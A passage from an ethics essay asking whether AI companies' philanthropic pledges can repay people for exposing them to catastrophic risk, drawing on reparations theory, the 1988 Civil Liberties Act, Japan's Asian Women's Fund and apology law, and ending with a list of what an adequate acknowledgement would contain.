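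The stake that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government would be a poor substitute for such a charge, because it would create a conflict of interest. It would be safer to pay the people who bear the risk and leave the decision to officials whose budget does not depend on what they decide.

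## Whether payment counts without acknowledgement

If $9,900 arrived in the farmer's bank account without explanation, he might take it for foreign aid, a prize or a mistake. He would be richer, but he would not know that a company had endangered him or that it thought it owed him anything. Acknowledgement means telling the people affected who did what to them, and that they deserved better.

According to *Making Amends* (Walker 2006), a chapter by the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, a payment without acknowledgement may be charitable, generous or even obligatory, but it does not make amends.

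### Payments that express regret

Hayenhjelm argues that compensation can right the wrong as well as repair the harm, provided it expresses regret and apology.

Her argument starts from the philosopher Jean Hampton's idea that a wrongful act conveys a message about how little the victim counts. Replacing what the victim lost leaves that message in place, so compensation rights the wrong only if it conveys the opposite. The Bullingdon Club's payments failed to do this because its members went on wrecking restaurants. Hayenhjelm contrasts the club with a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner an entire collection of seashells. The shells hardly reduce the owner's loss, but they show clearly that the child is sorry.

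She judges whether a payment is apologetic using a borrowed list of what an apology conveys: that the incident happened and was inappropriate, and that the speaker is responsible for it, regrets it, and intends not to do it again. A payment rights the wrong if someone who knew the facts would think it apologetic enough to deserve forgiveness. She does not require the victim to forgive, because people vary greatly in how readily they forgive.

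Hayenhjelm thinks that someone who pays without apologizing still admits that the incident happened and that they are responsible, since otherwise there would be nothing to compensate for. But this holds only if the payer presents the money as compensation. A company that presents its pledge as generosity makes neither admission.

She also suggests, without arguing for it, that compensation can fully make up for a wrong only where society publicly recognises the right that was violated. No country clearly recognises a right against exposure to catastrophic risk, so a company acting on its own might be unable to fully make up for imposing that risk, even if it paid and apologised.

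### Why money alone falls short

The philosopher Bernard Boxill argued in a 1972 article on reparations for slavery that wrongdoers owe their victims an admission of error as well as repayment. In his simplest example, as summarised by Oxford University Press, Dick steals Tom's bicycle. If Dick returns it without admitting he was wrong, Boxill argues, he implies that Tom "has been treated in a manner that befits him", and so still does not regard Tom as an equal.

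Boxill distinguishes reparation from payments that make future competition fairer, as Pomona College's *Reparations for Slavery* (2019) explains. A government can spend more on poor children's schools without admitting that it wronged them. A public wealth fund could likewise pay every citizen a dividend for decades without anyone admitting a wrong.

*Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations* (Walker 2014) argues that the main task of reparations is to address our exposure to a second injury after a serious wrong, which Walker calls moral vulnerability. People normally assume that they can call others to account, and that others can do the same to them. Someone who complains of a serious wrong tests this assumption. If the wrongdoer ignores her, or her community sides with him, she suffers the second injury of learning that her complaints do not count.

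Her account helps explain why some wronged people refuse compensation. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Lakota Sioux compensation for taking the Black Hills. The Lakota have left the money untouched, although many of them are very poor and the sum had grown to more than $500 million when Walker wrote. They want the land back, and they reject the idea that the government's only wrong was failing to pay for it.

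An acknowledgement need not include an apology. In 1994 Florida compensated survivors of a white mob that burned down the Black town of Rosewood in 1923. The state did not apologise, but it admitted that it had failed to prevent the destruction. Some people called the payments reparations, because no American government had previously accepted responsibility for racial violence against African Americans.

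Radzik (2013), in *Moral Repair and the Moral Saints Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what simpler theories leave out. If making amends meant only repaying a loss, a rich friend could do it for the wrongdoer. If it meant only punishment, the wrongdoer could suffer in private without the victim knowing. If it meant only repentance, he could change his ways without apologising or paying for the damage. Radzik thinks amends must repair the relationship, because a wrong insults the victim and gives her reason to expect further wrongs. The wrongdoer must therefore admit what he did in a way that invites her reply, repair the harm as far as he can, and become someone she can reasonably trust.

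In a review of Radzik's book *Making Amends*, Calhoun objects that a victim need not go back to trusting the wrongdoer in the matter where he broke that trust. The wrongdoer can make amends partly by no longer asking for it. For example, a friend who has given away a secret might stop asking to hear any. An AI company that did the same would accept outside control over its releases and stop asking the public to rely on its judgement.

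### If building AI is justified

These arguments are about people who did wrong, but a company head may reply that building AI was the right decision. Radzik's version of the cabin case gives that reply some support. The traveller has damaged the owner's property but has not wronged him, so it makes no difference whether she or a friend pays for the repairs. If building AI is justified in the same way, a company might owe people money but no apology.

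Feinberg and Williams would disagree, because they think a justified act can leave a moral remainder, such as a fair complaint from the people it affected. I find their view more convincing where the act puts somebody's life at risk, but it changes what the company should admit. The company should say that it endangered people who had not agreed, and that they can fairly complain even if its reasons were good, but it need not say that it should never have built AI.

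It might also object that nobody has suffered any harm yet and that it cannot identify eight billion people. Bennett (2026) answers both points in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*. He argues that if amends were only compensation for harm, people would owe nothing for a harmless wrong or for destroying their victim completely. He imagines a young man, Bryson, who spends a drunken night with friends trampling gardens and keeping a neighbourhood awake. A few days later, Bryson apologises publicly in the local pub. He does not know exactly whom he wronged, he has no money, and the residents have already mended their fences. So he offers to work in anyone's garden, and says he will trim the hedges anyway if nobody comes forward. Bennett thinks nobody could reasonably ask more of him.

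### Two payments of about the same size

During the Second World War, the United States forced Japanese Americans from their homes and held them in camps. Congress responded decades later with *Public Law 100-383* (U.S. Congress 1988), which includes the Civil Liberties Act. In it, Congress called the internment a "grave injustice", said there had been no adequate security reason for it, and blamed "racial prejudice, wartime hysteria, and a failure of political leadership". Congress also apologised on behalf of the nation and offered each survivor $20,000. President Reagan said at the signing that he was there "to right a grave wrong" (The Saturday Evening Post, *30 Years Ago*, 2018).

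The $20,000 payment was modest, about $18 a day for someone who had spent three years in a camp. Congress described some of the losses as incalculable, so it cannot have thought the money would cover them. But it told the Attorney General to find the survivors without waiting for them to apply, and to try to pay the oldest first. Lee, in *Apology, Payment 48 Years in Making*, describes a ceremony in Los Angeles in October 1990 at which Teru Noda, aged 100, laughed and waved her cheque above her head.

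The US government paid more than 82,250 people, according to the Justice Department's *Ten Year Program to Compensate Japanese Americans Interned During World War II* (1999). NCRR (2002), a Japanese American campaign group, reports only 30 refusals. That number probably understates people's doubts, because anyone who did not refuse in writing within 18 months counted as having accepted.

During the same war, the Japanese army held women captive in brothels, where soldiers repeatedly raped them. In 1995 Japan created the Asian Women's Fund, which offered each survivor 2 million yen (almost $17,000) in "atonement money". Each recipient also got a letter from the prime minister. In the first version, *Letter from Prime Minister to the Former Comfort Women* (Hashimoto 1996), Ryutaro Hashimoto offers his "most sincere apologies and remorse" and refers to the Japanese military's involvement. But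 he speaks only of Japan's "moral responsibilities", and he calls these feelings "personal", a word missing from versions sent after 1998. In a separate statement that the fund published, the government said its legal position had not changed.

The atonement money came from private donors. This looks like a deliberate choice, because the government could have paid the women itself with about an eighth of what it spent supporting the Fund's activities. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the government spent about 4.8 billion yen on that support, and donors gave about 600 million.

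| | Civil Liberties Act | Asian Women's Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to each person | $20,000 | 2 million yen (almost $17,000) |
| Who provided it | The US government | Private donors |
| Responsibility accepted | A grave injustice, with its causes named | Moral but not legal responsibility |
| Effect on lawsuits | Accepting the money settled all claims | Recipients could still sue |
| People paid | More than 82,250 | 285 in South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines |

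Walker reports that the 285 were a fraction of the survivors. Many refused because so much of the money came from private sources and because they did not think the government had clearly accepted blame in any of Japan's apologies. According to the Korean site Kyeol, Radhika Coomaraswamy, the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women, regarded the Fund as an expression of "moral concern" and called on Japan to accept legal responsibility. The Japan Times' *Filipino wartime sex slaves reject Hashimoto's apology* (1998) reported that five women in the Philippines took the money but rejected the letter.

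The apology mattered to other women. Maria Rosa Henson, also from the Philippines, said she was satisfied with the letter and had already forgiven Japan, though she continued her lawsuit. Another woman had wanted an apology from the emperor. The Asian Women's Fund quotes her as saying "So I feel better now" after receiving one from its president, a former head of the upper house of parliament.

The two payments were so close in size that the amount is unlikely to explain the different responses. The Japanese offer was legally the better one, since the women kept their right to sue. The offers differed mainly in who paid and what they admitted, so the different responses are what Boxill and Walker would predict. But the comparison is imperfect, because sexual slavery was a different and arguably graver wrong, and because Congress had also held long hearings with hundreds of witnesses and chose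 a sum close to what campaigners had suggested.

An acknowledgement can also lose its value later. After Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's denial in 2007, four Dutch survivors telephoned Marguerite Hamer, who had helped 79 women receive money from the Fund. According to Taipei Times (2007), they asked her, "How could they do this to me again?"

### The wording of two AI pledges

OpenAI's chair, Taylor, announced the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment in October 2025. He says part of it will go towards "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", but he does not say what the risks are or that they include people's deaths. He compares the work to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet, as if the danger came from the technology and not from any particular company. He describes the public as people OpenAI serves and does not say that it endangers them. He says AI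 must reflect "the world's collective interests" but does not mention whether the world agreed. He also welcomes OpenAI's ability to "keep pushing the frontier of AI", which is nearly the opposite of intending not to impose the risk again.

The Anthropic founders pledged 80% of their personal equity to a broad philanthropic purpose. The pledge doesn't mention any risk, the people exposed to it, their lack of consent or the founders' part in it. The company's share-sale filing describes the pledges as "voluntary", which is accurate but not how someone repaying a debt would normally describe the payment.

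The Windfall Clause report's remark that humanity will have borne the risk of innovation comes closer to an acknowledgement than either pledge, but it does not say who imposed that risk.

OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic were not trying to apologise, so their wording is a problem only for someone who wants to count the money as repayment for risk.

### A warning is not an admission

Company heads can reply that they have been unusually open about the risk. Three of them signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Anthropic has repeated the warning to its investors. Few industries have publicized the dangers of their own products in this way, and tobacco companies spent decades denying that smoking caused cancer.

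The warnings deserve credit for helping people outside the industry take the danger seriously and for giving governments time to act. A company that believed in the risk and hid it would wrong people more.

Suppose a man is building a bonfire beside a row of thatched cottages. He tells the neighbours that fire can destroy whole villages and that the council should make fire safety a priority. They have learned something useful, but he has not said that this fire is his, that he never asked them about it, or that they have any reason to object. The warning also makes it harder for him to claim later that he did not know the danger.

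The 2023 statement is similar. It compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which its signatories do not cause, and calls for the world to treat the risk as a priority without saying what the signatories owe anyone. Unlike an admission, a warning like this leaves most of the action to its audience rather than to the people issuing it.

### Apologising while carrying on

Builders often put up signs apologising for the noise while they keep drilling. People generally accept this because the builders usually have planning permission and the work will end. AI companies have no comparable permission and have not said when their work will end.

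Hayenhjelm argues that compensation can right a wrong if the payer sincerely regrets it and intends not to repeat it. But nobody can sincerely regret something they are about to do, so compensation offered before any harm occurs can only be unapologetic. It may tempt people to agree to a risk, or share its burdens more fairly, but it cannot justify imposing a risk on people who have not agreed. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a pledge to share AI's benefits makes building it acceptable.

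However, Hayenhjelm distinguishes two ways a risky activity can wrong people, by exposing them to the risk and by injuring some of them. Those responsible can later apologise for either. AI companies have already released many models, so they could apologise now for the exposure those models caused, even if nobody is ever harmed.

Sincere regret is harder for a company that plans to build another model. Hayenhjelm considers a nuclear power plant that everyone has agreed to build, although the people living beside it bear most of the risk. The community can sincerely regret burdening those people in particular without regretting the plant, especially if it spares them the next risk. But people have not agreed to the AI companies' plans, and every new model exposes the same people again.

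Feinberg's hiker suggests a partial solution. She can hardly promise not to break in if she is freezing again, but she can promise to check the forecast and carry a tent. A company that believes the race forces it to build could promise to help end the race, for instance by supporting binding limits on itself and its rivals. It could also commit to stopping if the risk passed a stated level, and let outsiders decide whether that level had been passed. If the company would not give up anything it wanted to do, its regret would be hard to tell from the Bullingdon Club's.

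### Admissions in court

A company's lawyers would probably advise against apologizing, because a plaintiff could quote the apology at trial. The law firm Conn Kavanaugh describes a Massachusetts case in which a defendant had allegedly said both "I'm so sorry" and "It was all my fault". The state's highest court held that the first was an expression of sympathy, which a statute keeps out of evidence, but that the plaintiff could use the second. The rule therefore encourages people to express sympathy without accepting responsibility, which is the kind of apology that counts least as acknowledgement.

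A legislature could protect full apologies as well. But *Why do apology laws fail* (2021) argues that keeping apologies out of evidence makes apologising less legally risky, so insincere defendants do it more often. NCJRS, a US government library of research on justice, summarises a different proposal, in which courts could consider an apology when they set damages and award less for intangible losses. That would reward apologies, though it might reward insincere ones too.

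Acknowledging that they put people at risk may create little legal danger for AI companies. At present, a company generally owes nothing to people it has endangered but not injured, so the admission would give them little to sue over. If an AI system later injured someone, her lawyers could use the admission to show that the company knew of the danger, but they could already use its leaders' public warnings for that. Admitting carelessness would be much more damaging, but a company that believes it acted carefully and for good reasons can acknowledge the risk without calling itself careless.

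Congress took another approach in 1988. It plainly admitted that the internment was wrong, and anyone who accepted the $20,000 gave up further claims over it. A legislature that charged AI companies for risk could similarly require them to acknowledge that they had exposed people to it, and let the payment settle claims for that exposure. The settlement should cover only past exposure. If it also covered future injuries, the farmer would be giving up claims worth far more than $9,900.

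### What an adequate acknowledgement would contain

A company that wanted its payment to count as repayment for risk would have to tell people the following:

1. What it is doing to them. By building and releasing its systems, it exposes them to a chance of death or of permanently losing human control. It should give its own estimate of that chance, however rough.
2. Whom it is exposing. This means everyone alive, including people who have never used AI, and later generations who might be born into a world that humans no longer control.
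3. That they did not agree. The company should admit that it never asked most of them, and that some have objected.
4. Its own part. It should name itself and the people who took the decisions. It can explain the pressure from rivals, but as a reason for its choice and not as a substitute for having made one.
5. That they can fairly complain. This is true even if the company believes that building AI was the best choice available.
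6. What the money is for. It should state how much of the payment is for risk, how it arrived at the figure and how much it still owes. Money for lost jobs or for charity does not belong in this total.
7. What it will do differently. It should set out what would make it stop, and who outside the company can hold it to that.
8. How they can answer. The farmer in Malawi will not read a company blog in English. He might hear a radio broadcast in Chichewa, and he would need somewhere to send his reply and someone with a duty to read it.

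The company can write all of this itself, but Walker thinks a wrongdoer's own statement is not enough, because a wrongdoer cannot speak for the community whose standards it broke. A parliament or an international body would have to confirm that people have a right not to face such risks without their agreement, and that the company violated that right.
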